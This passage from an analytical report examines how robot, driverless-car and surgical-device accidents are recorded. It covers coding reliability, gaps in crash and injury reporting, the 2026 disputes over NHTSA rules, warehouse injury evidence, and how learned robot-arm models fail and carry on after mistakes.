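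There is good evidence that the choice of categories affects which causes appear common. Maintenance appears far less often in the official codes for US robot deaths than in the narratives, and the German insurer's low figure for maintenance probably depends on which category it used for jams. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean investigation reports, counted a factor only if the report explicitly named it as a cause or contributor. Coders following that rule may agree perfectly and still repeat any mistake the investigator made.

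Even when nobody disputes the events, investigators can explain them in several ways. In 1995, a pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", and the plane turned toward mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven ways to explain that entry, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, charts that didn't match the computer's database, poor training and the lack of an international standard. All fit the events, but an investigator who stops at the pilot's failure will record human error. Leveson also notes that workers routinely depart from written procedures to get the job done, so an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule.

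Most of the relevant research on agreement concerns the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts human and organizational causes into 19 categories. The US Department of Defense used a more detailed version with about 150 codes. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 military aviation safety students into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two accidents. At least half the groups agreed on 91% of the codes that didn't apply, but on only 14.6% of the codes that groups selected as causes.

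Overall agreement can look high despite this. Suppose two groups each choose 10 causes from 150 codes and have three in common. They also agree in rejecting 133 codes, so they agree on 136 of the 150, or 91%. But they share only three of the 17 codes that either group chose. Kappa, a common measure that adjusts for chance, gives a more realistic result:

kappa = (0.907 − 0.876) ÷ (1 − 0.876) = 0.25

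Here 0.907 is the observed agreement and 0.876 is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

This was the main issue in a dispute over Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell's *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a review of 14 papers that found mostly acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, objected that three of the studies listed as reliable had good overall scores only because of codes that clearly didn't apply. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the detailed system was unreliable. Shappell replied that the extra codes weren't part of the original system, and that some studies had asked people to find the causes before classifying them.

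In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) removed both difficulties. They asked 125 trained safety professionals to sort 95 causes, already extracted from accident reports, into the 19 categories. Agreement was acceptable. The two studies are compatible, because people may agree on how to label a cause while disagreeing about what the causes were. But the military study also used many more codes, so the comparison doesn't show which difficulty matters more.

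Medical research suggests that reviewers can agree well when they have few categories to choose from. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers assessed 430 surgical deaths for errors in areas such as communication and decision-making. Kappa was 0.89 for whether such an error had occurred and 0.69 across all four areas. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts classify observations from heart operations using HFACS, and kappa was about 0.64.

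None of these agreement studies was about robots. In the Ohio claims study, Suresh and colleagues had two reviewers independently code each robot's type and surroundings, and a third examined disagreements. This procedure is sensible, but their methods don't include measuring how often the first two disagreed.

The objection is strongest against claims about human error and weakest against physical facts such as a broken instrument. The wrong-picture pattern falls in between. Uber's recorded data shows what the software classified and predicted at Tempe, so that case hardly depends on an analyst's judgment, but the palletizer case depends on a short narrative.

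### Testing the objection

Several tests could separate patterns in the machines from patterns in the paperwork:

- **Compare robots with ordinary machines.** Analysts could apply the same six patterns to accidents involving conveyors, human-driven cars and conventional keyhole surgery. If stepping in is just as common in conveyor accidents, it isn't specific to robots. Earlier research on lockout deaths involving other machines suggests that it may not be.
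- **Separate finding from sorting.** Coders who don't know which patterns the researchers expect could list the causes of each accident, while others sort a fixed list. Researchers should report agreement on the chosen causes separately from agreement on the rejected ones.
- **Compare two accounts of the same event.** *Getting the whole story* matched patients' complaints with hospital staff's reports. The sample used to check the coding had 127 events, and its counts imply that patients and staff both reported only 41 of them. Researchers could similarly compare a company's crash report with the federal investigation. If the apparent cause changes with the author, the pattern depends partly on who writes the report.
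- **Check narratives against machine data.** The language model that often misread who hit whom in driverless-car crashes failed a test of this kind, and human coders could take the same one.
- **Use changes in the forms.** Researchers could compare US death narratives from just before and just after 2011, when longer ones became possible, to see how much of the rise in mentions of maintenance comes from the extra space. With fewer than two robot deaths a year, they would need to include deaths involving other machinery.

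Better forms would help too. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* calls for more structured and detailed narratives, and Schoonover and colleagues suggest a standard classification for robot-related injuries. But a standard form can make everyone repeat the same error. If it had a box for "worker skipped lockout" and none for "supervisor allowed it", coders could agree completely about Ajin and still miss the supervisor's role.

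## What do the reporting systems miss?

Reporting systems can miss a robot injury because nobody wrote the word "robot", and a crash because the damage cost too little. The reports that exist often lack basic facts about the machine, and companies can keep some facts about crashes confidential. The systems also can't record injuries that robots prevented, and they rarely link a worker's strained shoulder to the robot the worker was trying to keep up with. These two effects may well be larger than the harm from robots hitting people.

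### Finding the cases

When Layne searched for robot deaths, the official US codes for the source of an injury had no category just for robots. The 41 deaths found were spread across many codes. The largest code listed, for product assembly machinery "not elsewhere classified", covered only nine. Surgical robots share a code with many other kinds of medical equipment. Anyone counting by code would either miss most of the robots or include many other machines.

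Layne therefore searched the narratives for keywords. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41, and Layne found the other five using other terms. The search left out words such as "manipulator", "effector" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot), and Layne thinks the total is probably too low. Searching for brand names wouldn't have helped, because the census removes proprietary information from its narratives. If an employer identified a robot only by its brand, the census version might describe it just as a machine.

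Suresh and colleagues used a longer list of keywords for the Ohio claims, including "teach pendant" and "servo motor", but more than half of the matches didn't involve a robot. Reading every match removes these, but it can't find claims that contain none of the keywords.

To estimate how many cases they missed, researchers would have to read a sample of the claims that didn't match. Neither study describes such a check, which would take a lot of reading. Suppose 300 of a million non-matching claims involved robots. Researchers who read a random 10,000 of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. So even if they found none, they couldn't confidently rule out 300 missed cases, which is a lot compared with Ohio's 1,076.

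Industry codes can also assign a case to the wrong sector. Suresh and colleagues counted 808 claims in manufacturing and 158 in services, but 98 of the service claims came from temporary workers whose agencies had sent them to manufacturing sites. Adding those raises manufacturing's share of all claims from 75% to 84%. The rise in annual service claims, from six to eight over the period, is weak evidence that robots are injuring more people in service jobs, because it could easily be chance and most of the sector's claims came from factories.

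Some injuries never become claims. Suresh and colleagues note that workers may not file because they fear retaliation, can't afford to miss work or don't understand the system. Ohio's state insurer also doesn't cover many contingent workers or the self-employed.

Layne reported in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was exploring separate codes for robots. Codes like these would make future cases easier to find, but they would solve only part of the problem:

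- Government staff assign codes from the documents they receive, so someone still has to mention the robot. In Ohio, software assigned the event codes from the narratives alone.
- Older cases would keep their old codes unless someone went back and changed them. Suresh and colleagues, publishing in 2026, still used a 2012 edition of the classification and a keyword search.
- A code for "robot" wouldn't show whether the machine had a fence, which software it was running or what it was doing at the time.

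### Facts missing from the narratives

The Ohio reviewers tried to determine a few basic facts about each robot from the short narratives. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest possible share of "yes" answers, depending on the true answers in the unknown cases.

| Question | Yes | No | Unknown | Possible share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the robot mobile? | 64 | 937 | 75 | 6–13% |
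| Was the robot powered? | 522 | 202 | 352 | 49–81% |
| Was the robot in a cage? | 150 | 336 | 590 | 14–69% |

Estimates of the share of these injuries that involved a caged robot range from about 14% to 69%, which is too wide to be useful. If the true share is near 14%, most happened where there was no gate, and better interlocks would prevent few of them. If it's near 69%, most happened despite a fence.

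Excluding the unknown cases, 31% of the robots were caged (150 of 486). That share may not hold for all the robots, because the unknown cases may differ from the known ones. A supervisor is more likely to mention a cage when the worker climbed into it than when it stood in the background.

Death narratives have improved. Layne could identify the type of robot in 10 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 20 of the 22 after that. But privacy rules kept Layne from publishing the type in 13 of those 30 deaths, because those types had too few cases to report without risking disclosure. There are fewer than two deaths a year, so this would remain a problem even if every narrative were complete.

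Workplace records usually omit the robot's model and software version. This matters more as companies update their machines more often. Waymo could trace its school-bus problem to a single software release. If a warehouse robot developed a similar fault after an update, the injury reports would probably give the date and employer but not the version, so an investigator couldn't easily separate robots with the update from those without it.

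Crash reports have many more fields but also have gaps. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that one field groups Levels 3 to 5 together, although only Level 3 relies on a human to take over. The reports also show whether automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but not always whether it was still driving at impact. And companies use "minor damage" loosely. IIHS thought it obviously meant a scratched bumper in some narratives and something more like a broken rear windshield in others.

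As a result, researchers discard most of the data. IIHS excluded 25% of the unique records it investigated because the event wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the rest because people wouldn't normally report such minor crashes to the police. That left about one record in six (0.75 × 0.22 = 0.165).

### Crashes below the threshold

NHTSA's 2025 amendment removed some crashes from the data. If a car using Level 2 driver assistance hits a barrier and needs towing, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash unless it meets another criterion, such as an air bag deployment. Consumer Reports criticized this change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) and argued that many companies were already drastically underreporting crashes.

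For driverless cars, the reporting systems mainly miss minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the driverless one. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many cases in which a stationary vehicle was struck. After reviewing thousands of reports, the agency concluded that fender benders were less likely to lead to useful investigations.

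State regulators disagreed. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argues that a car that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision, even one started by another driver, may have a fault in its detection or response. A series of low-cost, low-speed crashes on the same type of road could be an early sign of that fault.

However, AAMVA slightly overstated the change. It said the new rule requires a monthly report only if damage exceeds $1,000 *and* the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or hit another one. NHTSA's text joins the two conditions with "or". If another driver causes $5,000 of damage to a stopped robotaxi, the company must still report the crash. The rule excludes only crashes in which another vehicle ran into the driverless one and damage was $1,000 or less, and AAMVA's concern still applies to those.

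The amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025, also makes trends harder to interpret. A later fall in reports could mean safer cars or just narrower reporting rules. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing only crashes that had to be reported under both versions of the rules, such as those in which an air bag deployed.

A serious crash can also go unreported because the manufacturer doesn't know about it. The duty to report begins only when a company has "notice". Consumer Reports (2026) described two fatal crashes, both investigated by the NTSB, that involved Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it hadn't designed the data collection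 program to transmit crash data.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require manufacturers to identify crashes if they have the technical ability. NHTSA replied, correctly, that "notice" already includes information from any source and in any form. But a company that collects no crash data from its cars may have no information to report. If Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes, it could easily never learn of less serious ones.

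### What companies can withhold

Until May 2026, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact all its crash narratives, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla then released all 17 narratives. Electrek concluded that the automated system wasn't at fault in most of the crashes.

But the narratives revealed that a remote human driver was controlling the car in at least two crashes, a failure mode outsiders hadn't known about. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help because the car wouldn't move forward. The remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a curb. Both crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers aboard, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

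The report form has a field for the type of driver. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla first entered a remote driver there after a 2 mph crash in Houston. Tesla's other 21 reports left the field blank or listed someone in the vehicle, so a researcher relying on it would find only one of the three remote-driver crashes described in the narratives. Listing the safety monitor may have been technically correct, since the monitor was in the car, but it would hide who was steering. IIHS has asked NHTSA to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person only advises the software.

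Tesla has continued to withhold details of some fatal crashes involving its Level 2 driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which the Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, and each possible reason would need a different fix. The software could have braked for something that wasn't there or stopped because the driver wasn't responding, or the driver could have braked.

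Another redacted report concerns a Tesla that crossed a highway median and killed a man, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's data lists driver assistance as engaged, but that alone doesn't establish that the software steered the car across the median. In the Katy, Texas, crash, for example, the driver had overridden the software with the accelerator.

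NHTSA staff can read the redacted text, but the agency told commenters that federal law prevents it from sharing confidential information even with state governments. A state deciding whether to allow a company's cars on its roads may therefore know less about their crashes than NHTSA does.

Some secrecy may be reasonable, because a detailed narrative could reveal how a company's software works. Consumer Reports accepts that trade secrets may need protection but thinks the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Tesla's competitors presumably have trade secrets too, and none of them redacted every narrative, which suggests that a company can explain a crash without revealing much about its software.

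### The 2026 dispute over crash reporting

Consumer Reports, IIHS and AAMVA supported NHTSA's request to extend the reporting program for three years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of driverless vehicles, objected to continuing the program in its current form.

| Group | Main requests | NHTSA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Fewer redactions; a duty to find crashes when the technology allows it | Federal law limits disclosure; "notice" is already broad |
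| IIHS | Monthly mileage by location; one record per crash; no fully redacted narratives | Mileage would change the program's focus; NHTSA will consider ways to present the data better |
| AAMVA | A field for whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for | The form already has one |
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation | No Level 2 reports; no reports of minor damage; automation counts only if on within five seconds of the crash | Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations; 30 seconds allows for confusion during handovers |

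The field that AAMVA requested is one of the three that companies can ask to keep confidential, so it may be of limited use to state regulators.

The carmakers' strongest argument is about workload. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the whole program takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules. But companies also have to check crashes that turn out not to qualify. Between 2018 and 2022, carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under a separate program. If checking each one took 15 minutes, that would add 4,500 hours a year, almost a quarter of NHTSA's estimate. The workload will probably grow, because by the 2025 model year roughly half of new vehicles were available with hands-on Level 2 assistance.

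This is a good reason to simplify the process but a weaker reason to drop Level 2 reports. The Alliance says NHTSA would still receive plenty of information through its older early warning system, but NHTSA explains in its supporting statement that those reports don't identify vehicles with driver assistance. They also arrive only quarterly and depend on someone making a claim or alleging a defect, so they would be a poor way to find a fault in a particular driver-assistance system.

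The five-second limit, which the Alliance took from European rules, would also exclude potentially important crashes. Suppose a car drifts toward a barrier, and the driver takes over but loses control eight seconds later. The company must report that crash under the current order if it is serious enough, but wouldn't have to under the Alliance's proposal, even if the software had created the emergency.

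NHTSA said in May 2026 that it would send the order, unchanged, to the White House budget office for approval. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The Alliance had argued that a program covering most new cars should go through rulemaking, which will give every side another chance to ask for changes.

A month later, NHTSA withdrew a proposed program called AV STEP. Participating companies would have had to meet reporting and public disclosure requirements in exchange for possible exemptions from vehicle safety standards, according to the law firm Crowell (2026). Without the program, the crash-reporting order remains the main federal source of data on driverless cars.

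### Late, repeated and hidden device reports

Medical device reports have different weaknesses. Those in MAUDE, the FDA's public database, can arrive long after the event. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than four million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within the required 30 days, while 9% took more than six months. Many others had missing or invalid dates, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they were late.

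A delay matters most when a defect is spreading. If a hospital's report of a faulty instrument takes six months to become public, surgeons elsewhere may keep using the same model until then.

*Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications* (Cooper et al., 2013) compared FDA reports on surgical robots with court records and news stories, and found eight cases in which the report to the FDA was missing, late or inaccurate. This method could find only cases that had led to a lawsuit or press coverage. Most complications lead to neither, so the study shows that underreporting happens but not how common it is.

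The same event can also appear more than once. A hospital, the manufacturer and the patient may each send a report, and the public versions omit the personal details that would make them easy to match. Since 2018 the FDA has also let manufacturers of many devices summarize similar malfunctions in a single report, so one report can cover several events. Duplicates inflate the count and summaries lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

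In *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices*, a Kaiser Health News investigation, Jewett (2019) found that the FDA had for years let some manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems to an internal database that wasn't public. That database had received reports of at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. In 2016, the public database showed fewer than 100 incidents involving surgical staplers, while the internal one held nearly 10,000. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released the old data.

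Most of those staplers were probably handheld, so the figures aren't evidence that robots were more dangerous than people thought. But surgeons also use staplers with the da Vinci, and before 2019 a researcher looking for early signs of trouble would have seen only a tiny fraction of the relevant reports.

### Missing miles and near misses

IIHS wants companies to report how far their vehicles travel each month in each location. NHTSA declined to require this because it regards the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and because it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

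Mileage would also help NHTSA spot problems early. If two companies each report five collisions with cyclists, one after 100 million miles and the other after two million, NHTSA should probably investigate the second company first, but it has little reason to do so without the mileage.

The workplace data has the same gap. The Ohio researchers did not even have reliable counts of employees, and hours spent near a robot would be much harder to obtain.

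NHTSA also rejected requests to collect near misses and cases in which the automation successfully avoided a crash, again because of the extra work for companies. That may be sensible for every hard stop, since a large fleet probably makes thousands of them. But for rare and dangerous behavior, waiting for a crash can take a long time. Austin's schools counted 23 occasions on which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus. If each had a 1 in 200 chance of hitting a child, which is an invented figure, the chance of no collision in all 23 would be:

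0.995²³ ≈ 0.89

So a regulator who relied on crash reports would have had an 89% chance of seeing nothing. NHTSA found out because it also uses other sources, such as complaints and news stories. Factories have nothing like the cameras on school buses, so the only record of a near miss may be an internal one that the employer has no duty to share.

### Harm without contact

Some robot injuries don't involve the robot touching anyone. Overexertion accounted for about a fifth of the Ohio claims and 27% of their cost, counting only claims that mentioned a robot. A warehouse worker who strains a shoulder picking items from shelves that robots deliver might write only "picking items", and a keyword search for robots would miss the claim.

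Researchers measure these effects by comparing total injuries in places with more and fewer robots. This comparison also captures injuries that cannot appear in accident records because robots prevented them by taking over heavy or dangerous jobs.

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared local labor markets across the United States. It estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries were adopting robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the difference between a typical area and one with considerably more robots, reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year.

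That is a large effect compared with the number of people robots injure directly. Ohio averaged 54 robot claims a year. A workforce of only 4,500 would avoid that many injuries if the rate fell by 1.2 per 100 workers. The comparison is rough, because an injury in one dataset might not count in the other, and the benefit depends on a big increase in robots. Still, it suggests that studying only robot accidents could mislead people about whether robots make factories safer.

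The fall in injuries doesn't necessarily mean the remaining jobs became safer. If a robot replaces the ten workers with the most dangerous job in a plant, the injury rate falls even if everyone else's risk stays the same. The ten may be safer too, but if they lost their jobs, they could suffer in other ways. Gihleb and colleagues found that American areas with more robots had more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems.

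In Germany, the researchers followed the same people over time, which makes it easier to rule out changes in who was working as the cause. Greater exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of people's jobs by 4% and disability by 5%, but had no clear effect on mental health. Stronger job protection in Germany might explain the difference, though the two countries' data also differ.

Smaller studies have found similar results. Suresh and colleagues cite a review by Lowe and colleagues of 63 case studies in which small manufacturers used robots or automation as a safety measure. The projects generally reduced the risk factors for strains and similar injuries. But these employers chose automation partly to remove a hazard, so their results may be better than those of a company that buys robots only to increase output.

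The pattern may have been different in China. Suresh and colleagues cite *Robot Application and Occupational Injuries*, by Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2022), as evidence that injury rates in developing countries can rise in the first years after industries adopt robots, then fall as safety regulation catches up. This is plausible, since new robots probably jam more often and the people fixing them have less experience. A study's result could therefore depend on which years it covers.

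### The pace of warehouse work

The evidence conflicts most in warehouses. In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves to workers who stand in one place. This saves them miles of walking, but it also removes the pauses between items, so a worker can lift, reach and twist far more often in an hour.

Evans (2020) obtained Amazon's internal injury records for *How Amazon hid its safety crisis*, an investigation for the news organization Reveal. From 2016 to 2019, serious injuries were about 50% more common at warehouses with robots than at those without. Former and current workers blamed higher quotas. Amazon denied that robots made its warehouses more dangerous. It has also said its injury rates look high because it records injuries more thoroughly than other companies do. That might explain a gap between Amazon and its competitors, but it wouldn't explain the gap between Amazon's own warehouses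 unless those with robots also kept better records.

Amazon later published a comparison with the opposite result. It said that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries than its other sites and 18% fewer injuries that caused lost time. Both comparisons are fairly crude. Robotic warehouses tend to be newer and to handle smaller items, and either difference could affect injuries even without the robots. Conditions may also have improved between 2019 and 2022.

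Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, offer a possible explanation for some of the conflict. They found that robots in Amazon's warehouses were associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in less severe ones. If a warehouse started with five of each per 100 workers, severe injuries would fall to three and less severe ones would rise to almost nine, raising the total from ten to about twelve. Amazon and a union could then both be accurate if Amazon reported fewer severe injuries and the union reported more injuries overall.

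This doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because Reveal found more serious injuries at robotic sites and Amazon reported fewer injuries of both kinds. The studies may define serious injuries differently, and they cover different warehouses and years. But the pattern Burtch and colleagues found makes sense if robots take over some of the heaviest or most dangerous tasks and leave people with faster, more repetitive ones.

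Injuries might depend less on the robots than on the targets managers set. In December 2024, the Democratic staff of a Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's internal studies had linked the speed of work to injuries, and that the company had rejected some proposals to slow it down. Amazon called the report misleading and said one of the main studies was flawed. If speed is the cause, an employer could keep the robots and reduce injuries by lowering the quota. Testing this would require comparing each worker's pick rate with their injuries. Amazon can measure pick rates but doesn't have to report them to OSHA.

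## How do learned robots fail, and would existing records show it?

Most of the robots in the accident records followed written programs. A learned robot follows a trained model instead, so it can make a dangerous movement that no engineer wrote. In 2026 trials on real robot arms, learned robots often failed at simple tasks and then usually repeated the movement that had just failed. No official investigation appears to have found that a learned robot injured a worker. If a learned robot did injure someone, the report would probably look like any other robot accident report.

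### From a camera image to a movement

A common recent design is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and produces commands for the robot's motors. It typically works like this:

1. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, perhaps 50 or 100 times, while a computer records the images, the instruction and the motor commands.
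2. Training adjusts the model until its commands resemble the person's commands for similar images.
3. When the robot works alone, the model uses the current images and the instruction to produce a short stretch of movement.
4. The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle begins again.

Many models produce the movement in step 3 by "denoising". For example, the model in *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) cleans up a noisy set of movement codes and converts the result into continuous motor commands. A model that starts from random noise can produce different movements from the same image.

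The robot in the 1984 death had a cycle of 27 steps, from which a technician could have worked out where the arm would go. A learned robot has no such list, because its path depends on the images and each movement changes the next image. A shadow or a box two centimeters to the left can lead to a different path. Nobody can read the path from the model itself, which is a huge set of numbers. Engineers can run the robot many times and record where it goes, but this covers only the situations they tried.

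Watching a learned robot is therefore a less reliable way to predict its next movement. The worker who died in the 2018 case from The Machine Record had first watched two normal cycles, and those robots presumably repeated the same movements each time.

Engineers can still add a conventional safety system that overrides the model, such as one that slows the arm when someone comes near. This should prevent many injuries as long as the system detects the person.

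### Success rates on real arms

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four models on a cheap tabletop arm. They trained each model on 100 demonstrations per task and ran it 20 times on each task. Three of the models are vision-language-action models, and the fourth, ACT, is a simpler model that learns only by imitation.

| Model | Move a pen | Sort blocks by color | Pack snacks in a box | Put a pen in a holder | Average |
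|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 34% |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 33% |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 51% |
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 56% |

Overall, 139 of the 320 trials succeeded (43%). The arm has loose joints and imprecise motors, so the models aren't responsible for every failure. The samples are also small, so a robot that succeeds in 19 of 20 trials could have a true success rate from about 75% to nearly 100%.

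*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) criticizes the field for typically using fewer than 25 runs per condition and almost never reporting confidence intervals. In its tests on a research-grade arm, the best of four models took about seven times as long per operation as a person controlling the arm remotely.

Robots tend to do worse when the scene differs from their training data, but the size of the drop is uncertain. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), ACT succeeded in nine of 50 trials (18%) with familiar setups and three of 40 (8%) with unfamiliar ones. Chance could easily explain that difference.

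Learned robots can fail after changes a person would hardly notice. For *Where Success Breaks* (2026), researchers trained a robot on 50 demonstrations, then changed the tablecloth and background, dimmed the light from 980 to 560 lux and placed the objects at random. They report that under changes like these, robots mostly fail by narrowly missing at the last step, and that their training method reduced the problem. A mushroom that narrowly misses a plate is harmless, but a heavy casting released just short of a shelf could fall on someone's foot.

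Robots that do one job in a factory can perform far better than these. AGIBOT's G2 worked on an electronics production line for 140 continuous hours with a 99.9% success rate, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. If we assume, for illustration, that each operation took 20 seconds, the robot would have failed about 25 times in 25,200 operations, or once every five or six hours.

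Success rates don't measure danger to people. A robot that hit someone's arm while placing an object correctly could still count as successful, and most failures hurt nobody. Failures matter for safety partly because someone may have to step in and fix them, and many of the deaths involving older robots happened during such interventions.

### Carrying on after a mistake

Yu and Qiu also recorded how the robots behaved when they failed. In 171 of the 181 failed trials, the robot repeated movements or moved back and forth without making progress. In 130, it carried on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to the box after failing to pick up a snack. (They planned to assign each failure one main cause, but their counts add up to far more than 181, so they evidently recorded several per trial.)

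The robots recovered from only 19 of 127 recoverable mistakes. The recovery rate ranged from 3% for SmolVLA to 31% for π0.5.

One likely reason is that people usually train these models on successful demonstrations, which rarely show what to do after dropping something. In *Failing Forward* (2026), a version of π0.5 trained only on successes completed 11% to 16% of attempts at three unfamiliar tasks. Training it on corrected failures as well raised this to between 41% and 55%. These tests may have been simulated, but the same explanation would apply to a real arm.

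This behavior could endanger anyone who tries to help. If a robot drops a part, pauses and tries again, a worker who notices the pause might reach in to straighten the part just as the next attempt begins. The accident would resemble the deaths of workers in stopped robot cells, except that the robot would start moving again without anyone clearing a sensor or pressing reset.

Engineers could add a monitor that stops the robot when a failure looks likely. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested this idea on a model called GR00T, using a real robot arm and eight tasks, such as closing a drawer. The robot failed in 254 of 399 runs (64%). That rate probably isn't typical, because the researchers needed failures to study and had made their simulated tests harder for that reason.

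To limit false alarms, the researchers can set the alarm just above the highest warning score from a group of successful runs. If the next successful run is similar to the earlier ones, its chance of scoring higher than all of them is one in n + 1, where n is the number of earlier runs. The researchers had only 12 to 14 successes for this step, so with 13, for example, the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee was:

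1 ÷ (13 + 1) ≈ 7%

At that rate, a robot that completed 1,000 tasks in a shift would stop about 70 times for no reason. A manager might then switch the monitor off, as one at the Alabama gas-tank factory did with an oversensitive laser scanner. With 99 successful runs, the researchers could lower the rate to 1%.

### Misread instructions, repeat runs and updates

Sorting blocks by color was the hardest task in Yu and Qiu's trials. The robots were told to put the pink block in the plate and remove the others, and they succeeded in three of 80 attempts. They had trouble gripping in 75 of the 77 failures, so the low score may have more to do with poor gripping than with misunderstanding the instruction.

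Yu and Qiu noticed in early experiments that a robot could also complete a task without having the ability the task was meant to test. If the pink block had always been on the left during training, for instance, a robot could succeed by picking up whatever was on the left. It would then pick up the wrong block, without pausing, the first time someone swapped the blocks.

There is less evidence on whether a robot's behavior varies when the situation is exactly the same. *VLA-REPLICA* tested each variation only once per model because of limited time. Yu and Qiu ran each task 20 times with mixed results, but small differences in object placement could explain some of the variation.

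A dangerous movement may not recur when investigators try to reproduce an accident. If a robot makes such a movement in 5% of runs, the chance that 20 re-enactments all go well is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a series of normal runs wouldn't rule out the robot as the cause.

There also seems to be little published research on what happens when a company updates a working robot's model. Yu and Qiu's results suggest that important changes could go unnoticed if the company only compares success rates. ACT and SmolVLA succeeded almost equally often, but ACT carried on after an undetected error in 98% of its failures, compared with 70% for SmolVLA. A company that replaced SmolVLA with ACT would see about the same number of failures, but the robot would carry on after an undetected error in more of them.

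The best example of an update causing dangerous behavior is Waymo's August 2025 release, which led its cars to pass stopped school buses. Workplace robots can also share software, so a bad update could affect many of them at once. Amazon was running one large model on 500 robots by December 2026, according to the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub.

### Injuries, videos and lawsuits

Most of the public evidence about dangerous learned robots consists of press reports, videos and lawsuits about humanoids. A humanoid isn't necessarily a learned robot, though. A martial arts routine, for example, could be a preset sequence, with a learned model doing little more than keeping the robot balanced.

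The best-supported injury was to a five-year-old girl at a science museum in Xiangyang, China. A humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked her in the face during a martial arts show, and she lost four teeth, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident monitor. The museum's operator settled with her family, which is good evidence that the accident happened but doesn't establish its cause. The robot may have kicked exactly as planned while the girl was standing too close.

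Another of these summaries, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), describes a humanoid that hit and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. It calls this a malfunction but doesn't explain what went wrong.

Even in the United States, neither accident would have been reported to OSHA, because the victims were not employees. This gap could become more important. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub, and theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth.

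The known incidents involving people at work come mainly from videos of tests:

- **Suspended robots, 2025.** Heise's *Malfunction* describes a Unitree H1 that lashed out while hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory. Engineers switched it off before it hurt anyone. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes an H1 in a lab that thrashed so hard its crane collapsed, narrowly missing technicians. These could be two events or two versions of one.
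- **A kick, December 2025.** A smaller Unitree robot, the G1, kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). If the person it was copying had kicked, the robot may have worked as intended.
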